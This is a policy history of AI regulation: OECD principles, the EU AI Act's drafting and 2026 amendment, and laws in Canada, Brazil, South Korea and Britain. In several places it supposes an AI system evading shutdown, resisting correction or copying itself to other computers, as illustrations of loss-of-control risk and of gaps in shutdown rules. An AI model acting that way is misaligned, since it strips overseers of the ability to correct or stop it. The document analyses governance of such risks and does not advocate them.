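| Emulation | Officials follow respected countries or an accepted norm | Borrowed wording, including parts that suit local conditions badly, and little evidence about effects |
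| Coercion | A stronger country or institution attaches a condition | A treaty, loan or membership requirement that comes before the change |

Governments drafting the first AI laws could hardly learn from each other's results. Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022, more than two years before the EU's AI Act entered into force, so Canadian drafters could study the European text but not its effects. They might have learned how to define a term or organise a list of risks, but not whether the list contained the right ones.

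### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to influence rules worldwide through the size of its market. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this influence as non-coercive. It differs from the AI Act's direct legal reach over foreign companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the Act binds a company outside the EU if its system's results affect people inside. For example, a Korean company that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying the law. The Brussels effect would begin if the company sold the same version in Seoul, or if Korean legislators copied the rule.

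While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) assessed in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* whether its rules could spread through products (a *de facto* effect) or through legislation (a *de jure* effect).

The *de facto* effect depends on a company's costs. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and has already built a version that complies with European rules. Maintaining a separate version for other markets would cost €3 million a year in duplicated engineering, while selling the European version everywhere would cost €1 million in extra record-keeping and lost features. The firm will sell only the European version. If the figures were reversed, it would keep both. Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions to be expensive when compliance required a choice early in development, because the firm would have to maintain two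 sets of technology from that point on.

They identified four other conditions: a large market that multinational firms already serve, rules stricter than those elsewhere, regulators able to write workable rules, and customers who won't leave when compliance makes a product more expensive or slightly worse. They therefore thought an effect particularly likely for medical devices, some worker management systems and some legal software, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would have left most products unaffected.

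For legislation, Siegmann and Anderljung described four routes:

- A government may copy the EU's rules because it expects them to be good and to suit its own aims.
- The EU may promote its approach in international negotiations.
- Companies that already comply with European rules may find similar rules at home less of a burden.
- The EU may attach conditions, for instance in a trade agreement.

The first route could involve learning or emulation, and the last is a form of coercion if the other country has little choice. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the regime would spread through both products and legislation. They expected China to borrow more of it than the United States would, but not its protections for individuals against the state.

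They wrote that if other countries were going to adopt the EU's rules, it was especially important that those rules could adapt to increasingly powerful AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, so a country that copied it would have started with the same gap.

Fewer countries have copied the Act than its supporters hoped. Bologa, in *Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats*, contrasts Switzerland, which prefers small changes to existing laws, with Norway, which is incorporating the Act. Norway's decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal, because membership in the European Economic Area commits Norway to adopting most single-market law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets the Brussels effect against another theory, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments adjust to one another in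 a more cooperative, open-ended way. If that theory is right, a risk that one law omits should be easier to notice, because another country is likely to be trying a law that covers it.

### Canada, Brazil and South Korea

The three countries outside the EU that went furthest towards a similar general AI law had all adhered to the OECD's Recommendation.

| | Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
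|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content, decisions, recommendations or predictions | In the Senate's version, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives | A system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives, with varying autonomy and adaptability |
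| Higher-risk uses | Left to later regulations; in 2023 the government proposed seven classes, including hiring, health care and policing | A list including hiring, education, credit, health care, justice, policing and autonomous vehicles | A list including hiring, loans, health care, transport, energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities |
| Duties for the most capable models | None at first; the government proposed duties for general-purpose systems in November 2023 | In the Senate's version, extra duties for general-purpose systems that pose a systemic risk | Risk management and incident monitoring for systems above a compute threshold |
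| Status | Lapsed in January 2025 | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies | In force since 22 January 2026 |

According to the OECD, the Canadian government's companion document to AIDA said the bill was aligned with the OECD's Principles, the EU's proposal and an American risk management framework. The bill's original definition of an AI system had its own wording, but the government later proposed bringing it closer to the OECD's. Unlike the EU's proposal, AIDA would have let ministers decide by regulation which systems were "high-impact", so they could have added the most capable models without a new law. But the bill defined harm as physical, psychological or economic harm to an individual, or damage to an individual's property. A catastrophe would have counted because it would harm many individuals, but nothing in that definition would have prompted officials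 to plan for one.

AIDA lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, which ends a session and most unfinished bills. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, thought it unlikely to return in the same form, and reported signs in October 2025 that a new bill would focus on trust and data privacy. Canada had launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to help governments understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. Canada's work on those risks therefore continued without the law, while the next bill was expected to cover subjects closer to the old rights agenda.

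Brazil's bill is the closest in structure to the EU's law. It bans uses that pose an "excessive" risk, imposes duties on a list of high-risk uses and creates a supervisory authority. Most of the list matches the EU's, but it also includes autonomous vehicles. The Senate's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's 2023 revision.

South Korea's definition of AI combines phrases from both versions of the OECD's. Its references to "real and virtual environments" and given objectives resemble the 2019 text, while those to inference and adaptability resemble the 2023 one. A Korean vice-minister had chaired the group that prepared the 2019 text, so Korean officials were partly reusing language their own government had helped to write.

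The Korean law goes further than the other two on capable models because it is in force. Developers whose systems exceed a set amount of training computation must monitor safety incidents and identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. In 2025 the science ministry proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The duty covers risk in general, so a developer could satisfy much of it by studying bias or cyberattacks without testing whether its model resists correction. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

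### Did the omissions travel with the text?

If countries inherited their omissions from the EU, their bills would lack duties for the most capable models until the EU's text included them. The dates partly fit this explanation. As first introduced, neither AIDA nor Brazil's bill had separate duties for such models. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law and Brazil's Senate approved its revised bill in December 2024, after the EU had added such duties.

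ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also explains the same dates. Canada had introduced its bill five months earlier, and a commission of Brazilian jurists completed the draft behind Bill 2338 a few days after the release, too soon to respond to it. Canada's government then proposed duties for general-purpose systems in November 2023, shortly before EU negotiators reached a final agreement. This timing counts against the idea that other countries simply waited for the EU, although earlier European drafts were available to them.

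Brazil provides better evidence that a framing can survive a change in the list of risks. The Senate's version of the bill added a category for systemic risk, as the EU's law does, but kept the older language of rights, defining the category by serious effects on fundamental individual and social rights. This definition can cover catastrophes, since a biological attack would violate the right to life, but it encourages officials to look first at discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

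Governments seem to have shown a similar habit when they carried out the OECD's safety principle. Its wording was broad enough to cover work on loss of control, but they applied it to problems their ministries already handled. Five years after the Principles appeared, the OECD's examples of national action on robustness, security and safety were algorithmic impact assessments in Canada and Mexico, efforts to keep records of data, and laws on self-driving cars in countries such as Austria, Japan and Britain.

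### The 2024 revision

The OECD revised the Principles in May 2024. In its report to the Council that April, it had proposed a new clause in response to discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", especially at the AI safety summit Britain had hosted six months earlier. Under the final version, people should have mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

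This clause is the clearest case so far of officials adding a measure explicitly to address loss of control. The phrase "undesired behaviour" is important because it doesn't require proof of harm. For example, an operator could stop a model that had begun copying itself to other computers, even if no one yet knew why it was doing so.

The clause also has clear weaknesses. It calls for the mechanisms only "as appropriate", does not say who is responsible for them, and is part of a voluntary Recommendation. It also does not address the possibility that a system might interfere with the mechanism, so a company could install a shutdown command, test it on a model that does not resist shutdown, and consider the clause satisfied.

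The revision also added intentional misuse to what the safeguards under human rights and democratic values should cover. The OECD's examples were cyberattacks and disinformation, with no mention of biological or chemical weapons. In another clause, the revision replaced the four risks listed in 2019 with "harmful bias, human rights including safety, security, and privacy", along with labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD therefore described safety and security as parts of human rights, but gave loss of control its own clause.

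Some of the change came from new people and new forums. In 2023 the OECD set up a group on AI futures with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on keeping AI under human control, as one of three co-chairs. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) noted that few international groups focused on AI's future. Another co-chair, Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry, had also belonged to the 2018–2019 group.

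There is less evidence of what governments themselves thought. The OECD asked adherents to choose the top five risks of generative AI from a prepared list, and its chart shows answers from only seven of the 46. Cyberattacks and disinformation came first. Asked separately about priorities, respondents ranked aligning AI systems' objectives with human values among the more important, behind governance and responsible use.

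### Similar texts or similar problems

Governments can write similar laws without copying one another. Companies sell much the same recruitment software in Canada, Brazil and South Korea, and all three countries already had laws against discrimination. Their officials might well have listed hiring as a high-risk use even if they had never seen the EU's proposal.

The shared definitions are strong evidence of diffusion, because nothing about AI requires drafters to write that systems influence real and virtual environments. The shared lists of high-risk uses are weak evidence, since drafters may have identified the same uses independently. But even a shared definition does not identify the source. The EU took the OECD's revised definition for the AI Act, so a Brazilian phrase that looks European may have come directly from the OECD.

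Counting similar policies doesn't show how much the OECD Principles influenced them. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the organisation found that most national strategies shared themes with its Principles. But it sorted them under its own ten headings, and headings as broad as well-being and fairness will suit almost any strategy. Some governments also reported using the Principles, which is better evidence of influence but doesn't show what they would have written otherwise. Faveri and Bhasin's comparison of 74 strategies similarly can't show what caused any convergence it finds.

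To test diffusion quantitatively, researchers would have to track countries year by year and examine whether each became more likely to adopt a particular rule after its main trading partners or fellow OECD members had done so. They would also need to account for the size of each country's AI industry, its existing rights laws and worldwide shocks such as ChatGPT. Only a handful of general AI laws exist, so researchers would have more adoptions to study if they tracked definitions and individual clauses instead of whole laws.

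When countries' laws omit the same risks, it is even harder to tell whether they drew on a common source than when they list the same risks, because an omission leaves no distinctive wording to trace. Countries may have left out the same risks because they had the same evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect harms that are difficult to measure or have never happened. They give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth. They recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence about AI risks. They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States against 15 goals of this kind and found that all seven had substantial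 room to do more.

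## The EU AI Act, 2021–2026

The first version of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, had no separate duties for the most capable models. This was the European text Canada and Brazil could consult when they began drafting general AI laws. By the time the Act entered into force in August 2024, it required developers of such models to test them and report serious incidents. Successive drafts, consultation replies and lobbyists' papers show how the change came about, which makes the Act a good case for testing whether a law's list of risks can change while the innovation-versus-rights framing stays the same.

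### A law for products

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* for the proposed Act relied mainly on the power to make rules for the single market. It argued that national AI laws would otherwise diverge, so a company selling the same software in several countries would face several sets of rules. The Commission modelled the proposal on product safety law, under which a manufacturer of toys, machinery or medical devices must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it.

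For AI, the method worked like this:

1. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, specifies its intended purpose.
2. That purpose determines the risk category. The Commission proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems included AI safety components in products that already needed an outside inspection, and a list of stand-alone uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing.
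3. The provider of a high-risk system meets requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security, and confirms this before sale. For most of the listed uses, providers would do the checking themselves.
4. After the sale, the provider reports serious incidents, and national authorities can investigate and intervene.

A tool that ranks job applicants would go through every step. A spam filter would have almost no duties.

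A system could count as high-risk only if it might harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Officials described the listed stand-alone uses as having "mainly fundamental rights implications", so much of the new law dealt with harms to rights. They also promised a "balanced" approach, kept the requirements to what they considered the necessary minimum, and provided for sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision. These choices fit the innovation-versus-rights framing almost exactly. The requirements came from the expert group's 2019 Guidelines, in which long-term risks had shrunk to a paragraph and a footnote.

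But the Commission also limited the list to uses whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future", a test that had little to do with the framing. An official who thought advanced AI was decades away would have left loss of control off such a list, regardless of her views on innovation and rights. The White House had reasoned similarly in 2016.

### Models without a purpose

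A company might train a language model and sell access to two customers, one building a spam filter and the other a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the ranking tool is high-risk, so its maker is responsible for the quality of the training data and the accuracy of the results. But the maker has never seen most of that data and may have no contractual right to request it, since developers of general-purpose AI can often impose their terms on the companies that build on it (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). The model's developer could take on that responsibility, but it has no clear duties because the model it sold has no particular purpose.

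No developer would list helping someone make a toxin as an intended purpose of a general-purpose model. Product safety law addresses such cases through the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the Commission's proposal applied that concept only to systems that were already high-risk. A model that evaded its operators' attempts to shut it down would be left out for the same reason, because nobody intends that either. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared covering general-purpose systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

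Some other dangers fell outside the law for constitutional reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Commission excluded military AI from the start. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added explicit exclusions for national security and for systems used only for research and development. The law regulates the sale of products, so it has little bearing on a model that is still in its developer's laboratory.

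The product safety template is therefore a serious alternative to the framing as an explanation for why the Act regulates uses. A drafter who started from single-market powers would probably have regulated uses even without seeing AI policy as a trade-off between growth and rights. The framing does more to explain which uses the drafter would have listed.

### What the critics asked for in 2021 and 2022

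The Future of Life Institute told the Commission about the gap within four months, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. The institute warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", OpenAI's language model of the time. According to a passage quoted in notes on the paper, it asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, in place of categories based on a few stated purposes.

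Six days later, six academics, most of them at Cambridge, published their own reply, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). It pointed out that the Commission could add a use to the high-risk list only if the use fell within one of eight areas already named and was at least as risky as the uses already there. Covering a new kind of danger outside those areas would have required a new law. The reply recommended removing this restriction, adding "societal harm" as a ground for listing a system, and deciding how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before those systems dominated the market.

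Several of these academics worked at a centre that studies existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future), yet their submission doesn't mention human extinction, biological weapons or AI that resists control. It comes closest in suggesting that the law's wording on robustness mention "alignment", the technical term for making a system pursue the aims people intend, and mechanisms that shut a system down when its inputs or outputs leave a safe range. An official without a technical background could easily have overlooked both.

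The Future of Life Institute was similarly restrained the next year. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it argued that exempting general-purpose systems would push compliance costs onto small European firms and could leave Europe at a disadvantage against the United States and China. Its examples of harm included anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data, extremist content, and a chatbot that told somebody to commit suicide, but the paper did not mention loss of control. The institute added that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products. It proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse and submit their systems to an outside check before sale.

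In 2016 the institute's Anthony Aguirre warned the White House about pressure to hand over control to AI systems. Six years later, in Brussels, the institute based its arguments on small firms' costs and fundamental rights. This shift is some of the better evidence that the framing had an effect, because it suggests that advocates worried about other risks presented their case in the terms lawmakers were already using. The different settings could also explain the shift. The White House had asked an open question about the future of AI, whereas the Commission had published a draft law, and people who want to amend a draft tend to argue from its stated aims. Biased and abusive outputs were also the failures that anyone could demonstrate in 2022.

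Either way, a legislator who read these papers would have learned that general-purpose models needed rules, but not much about the most extreme reasons for having them.

### From exemption to duties

Governments first dealt with general-purpose AI by exempting it. Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency, and its compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

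Risto Uuk, who leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work and helped shape the later rules, has become less critical of the Slovenian text. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes it as the earliest hint that these systems might need their own treatment, which is true but leaves out what the treatment was. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) had criticized the new article for failing to address the harms.

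France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and, according to Uuk, proposed treating general-purpose models separately from other AI systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Under that position, providers of general-purpose systems would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI, but governments left the difficult details for the Commission to settle later.

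OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the 27 governments agreed on their position. They had been negotiating it for more than a year, so it can't owe much to ChatGPT. This weakens the common story that ChatGPT took European lawmakers by surprise and forced them to regulate models, though that story better explains how far they went afterwards.

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed classifying AI systems as high-risk if they write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that carried no risk. Parliament adopted a narrower position on 14 June, which would require developers of foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models trained on broad data) to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights,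 the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This lengthened the list of harms, but mostly with subjects already familiar to rights lawyers.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a joint text. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), written for these talks in July, opened with warnings from pioneers of the field about "the safety threat from advanced AI systems", a much blunter argument than the institute had used a year earlier. By October the negotiators were discussing a top tier, with outside audits, for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". They reached a deal in December.

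| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Explicitly exempt |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for foundation models, and more for those that generate content |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Basic duties for all models, stricter ones for models with systemic risk |

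Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models have only the copyright and training-data duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

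### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act defines a risk as systemic if it meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that companies build on the models.

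Lawmakers needed a way to identify such models before anyone had been harmed, and chose the amount of computation used in training. If it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Engineers estimate the figure with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

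The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. If engineers found a training method twice as efficient, a model could reach the same abilities with half the computation and escape the presumption of systemic risk. Lawmakers partly allowed for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold on other grounds and change the threshold without a new law. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to dangerous models. A developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission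 but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. South Korea's science ministry later proposed a threshold ten times higher for its own law.

The threshold matters to the history of the risk agenda because it ignores purpose. An authority could now single out a model without knowing what it was for, which in 2021 was the first thing it needed to know about a system. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* calls the approach a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, but raises doubts about how enforceable and future-proof it is. The earlier framing persisted, though. The definition still includes harm to fundamental rights, and the Act kept its duties on uses such as hiring alongside the new ones on models.

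### Who lobbied, and for what

Most of the public evidence on lobbying comes from a campaign group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, written just before the December 2023 deal, it reported that the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had risen from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million, or 16 per cent. It also counted meetings about AI in 2023:

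| | Total | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament | 277 | 185 | About one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 |

March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal, was the busiest month in Parliament, with 67 meetings.

These figures show that the industry had access to officials. They are weaker evidence of influence, and the spending total covers all of the industry's EU lobbying, not only its lobbying on AI. The companies' requests are more revealing. In March 2023, Microsoft told the Commission to base regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. The Commission's own proposal already followed this logic, so companies that wanted to keep duties off their models only had to defend the original design, which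 is easier than persuading officials to adopt a new one.

The big technology companies did not get everything they asked for. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, which it likened to regulating the details of car production instead of running crash tests. Microsoft wanted nearly the opposite, with rules that covered only the most capable models. The final Act has a stricter tier for those models but also places basic duties on the rest. Before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models. That now looks too strong, although Parliament's initial idea of treating text generators as high-risk did disappear after the busiest weeks of lobbying.

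Small companies may have had influence out of proportion to their budgets. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had about eighteen employees that autumn. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. He helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had also just raised a large sum. In the last weeks of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

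This kind of influence depended on what governments hoped the firms would become, which head counts and spending totals don't measure. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Three governments were prepared to risk the Act over duties on models, and they did so for industrial reasons. This is the clearest sign of the innovation side of the framing in the Act's drafting history. But other governments and Parliament insisted on the duties, so the framing made them harder to pass without keeping them out.

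### A divided civil society

Campaigners also had different priorities. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner analysed the policy and campaign documents of civil society organisations in Brussels. She found that established digital rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue in the AI Act, while newer groups that specialised in AI pressed for action on existential risks. She attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

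The finding helps explain the 2021 consultation. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, submitted its reply the day before the Future of Life Institute submitted its own, and focused on how well the proposal protected fundamental rights (EDRi, 2021). A group with years of experience in privacy and policing law will naturally look for privacy and policing problems in a new bill.

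The two camps were closer on general-purpose models than this suggests. Kris Shrishak, who wrote the June 2022 article with Uuk, worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The AI Now Institute, which concentrates on harms that AI already causes, also urged the EU to cover these systems and argued that their risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". People who feared biased hiring or runaway AI could support the same rule because they all wanted developers to be held responsible for their models.

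They disagreed more about which risks deserved attention. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk suited technology companies because it gave them access to senior politicians and distracted from harms AI was already causing. The group may be right about the access, but its argument fits less well with the companies' resistance to binding duties on their most capable models. Google wanted those duties removed altogether.

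### The Code of Practice

The Act's articles do not spell out how developers must assess systemic risks. Lawmakers left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from nearly a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

Any developer who signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

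- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large populations or important decision-makers

The main list of risks does not include discrimination or privacy. Earlier drafts had included large-scale discrimination, but in March 2025 the drafters moved it to a list of further risks that companies might consider. Rights groups objected that considering the harms at the centre of the original law had become optional for the most powerful technology it covered.

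The case for the shorter list is based on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A simple program trained on a company's hiring records can discriminate as much as any advanced model. The Act also had separate rules for hiring, lending and policing. In the final Code, the drafters partly met the objection to the shorter list by requiring signatories to search for other systemic risks and to consider risks to fundamental rights when doing so.

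That is more than an option, but the company decides what it finds. The definition is also less clear than the drafters needed. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2022 that one biased model can affect hundreds of products, unlike a small program used by one employer, and that argument still applies. Harmful manipulation is on the list, although people have deceived large populations without AI. On the other hand, an employer or the maker of a hiring tool can usually measure discrimination better than a model's developer, who doesn't know who applied for the job.

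The Code is voluntary. More than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta declined. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it accepted the commitments on loss of control and weapons but chose to show compliance with the copyright and transparency rules in another way. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and signing doesn't prove compliance, since EU lawmakers have described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

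### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act before most of it applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to start.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

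| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 (unchanged) |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |
| New bans on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

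Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed, and many member states were late in setting up their authorities. Lawmakers also cited the cost of compliance. They maintained that the changes would not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, but that is hard to accept for anyone whom an AI system treats unfairly before December 2027.

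The delay may last longer for some products. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software companies change their products often, so many will lose the exemption, but the rule gives them a reason to leave older products, such as hiring tools, unchanged.

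The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The European Union also gave the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

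By late 2026, the rules for AI models, which were added to the Act last, were enforceable, while the duties it had started with had not yet taken effect. The model rules did not depend on 27 national authorities or finished standards, so the stated reasons for delay hardly applied to them. The difference in timing therefore does not show that lawmakers had come to care more about loss of control than about discrimination. The new bans also added to the list of rights harms the Act covered.

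The postponement weakens one argument for the Code's shorter list, that other parts of the Act would deal with discrimination. A developer who has signed the Code must already assess whether its model could escape human control, but the maker of a CV-ranking tool built on that model has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements on biased data. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination and data protection laws that predate the Act, which the amendment leaves in force.

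## United Kingdom, 2021–2026

In a strategy published in September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the British government said it took the risk of loss of control seriously and set out actions to address it. Britain therefore doesn't fit the claim that early AI policies omitted the extreme risks, although a government can pay attention to a risk for years without requiring anything of the companies that might cause it.

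### Two actions in a plan for growth

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was mostly about growth. Ministers wanted to make Britain a "global AI superpower" with "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world", and cited more than £2.3 billion of public investment since 2014. They also discussed bias, transparency and fairness, so the strategy included both sides of the innovation-versus-rights framing.

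In a short passage on the longer term, the 2021 National AI Strategy acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might seem like science fiction, but said concern about systems not aligned with human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would focus first on existing systems. The strategy's later chapter on governance said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

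Two of the chapter's ten actions followed from this. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. Officials would also work with the security services, the military and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy's timetable allowed six months to set up horizon scanning for AI safety, but put the work on catastrophic risks in its slowest category, "the next 12 months and beyond".

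This went further than the White House had in 2016, when officials concluded that such concerns should have little effect on policy, and further than the EU expert group's 2019 Guidelines, which called for regular assessment without making anyone responsible for it. But both British actions were tasks for officials, and neither placed requirements on developers.

### Who pressed for the passage

In January 2021 the UK AI Council, which officially advised the government, published its *AI Roadmap*, which called for a national AI strategy. None of its 16 recommendations mentioned AGI or catastrophic risk, though it did urge the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. The council, which built on the Hall and Pesenti review, opened the roadmap with PwC's estimate that AI could raise British output by 10 per cent in 2030.

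A more likely source is a report published that June by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) asked the government to build extreme risks into its "upcoming AI strategy". Toby Ord was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the other two ran the think tank. They wrote while Covid-19 was fresh in ministers' minds, and argued that public support for preparing for disasters would soon fade. In the chapter on AI, they warned that a human-level system whose aims differed from people's would be an extreme risk.

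Several of the report's requests resemble commitments in the strategy:

| Request in *Future Proof* | Nearest commitment in the strategy |
|---|---|
| Track progress in AI, at £600,000 a year | Monitor progress in a more precise and timely way |
| Bring technical experts into government, at £1.5 million a year | Evaluate the government's technical expertise |
| Give safety researchers and others free computing, at £35 million a year | Evaluate the value of research infrastructure |
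| Stress-test AI systems throughout their lives, at £200,000 a year | No direct counterpart among the governance actions |
| Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons | No direct counterpart among the governance actions |

The similarity is suggestive, but without the drafts nobody outside government can tell whether officials took these ideas from the report or already had them. The report's costed requests appeared in the strategy as promises to evaluate. Cost is unlikely to explain all of this change, since the first two requests together came to £2.1 million a year.

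Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the strategy in a joint statement. They also noted that it lacked funding and asked the government to fund its commitments in the coming spending review.

Jess Whittlestone helped write the report's AI chapter. Two months later, she and other academics sent the European Commission a reply that mentioned neither extinction nor AI that resists control. In London, she and her colleagues wrote openly about both dangers. This difference supports the idea that advocates adapted their arguments to the setting, and that responses to the EU consultation therefore understated how worried some of them were.

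*A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019, said experts disagreed so much about the risk from "transformative" AI that it was not clearly sensible for a government to recognise it. It added that a House of Lords committee had endorsed evidence on cybersecurity and a possible AI arms race but had not recognised the risk from superintelligence.

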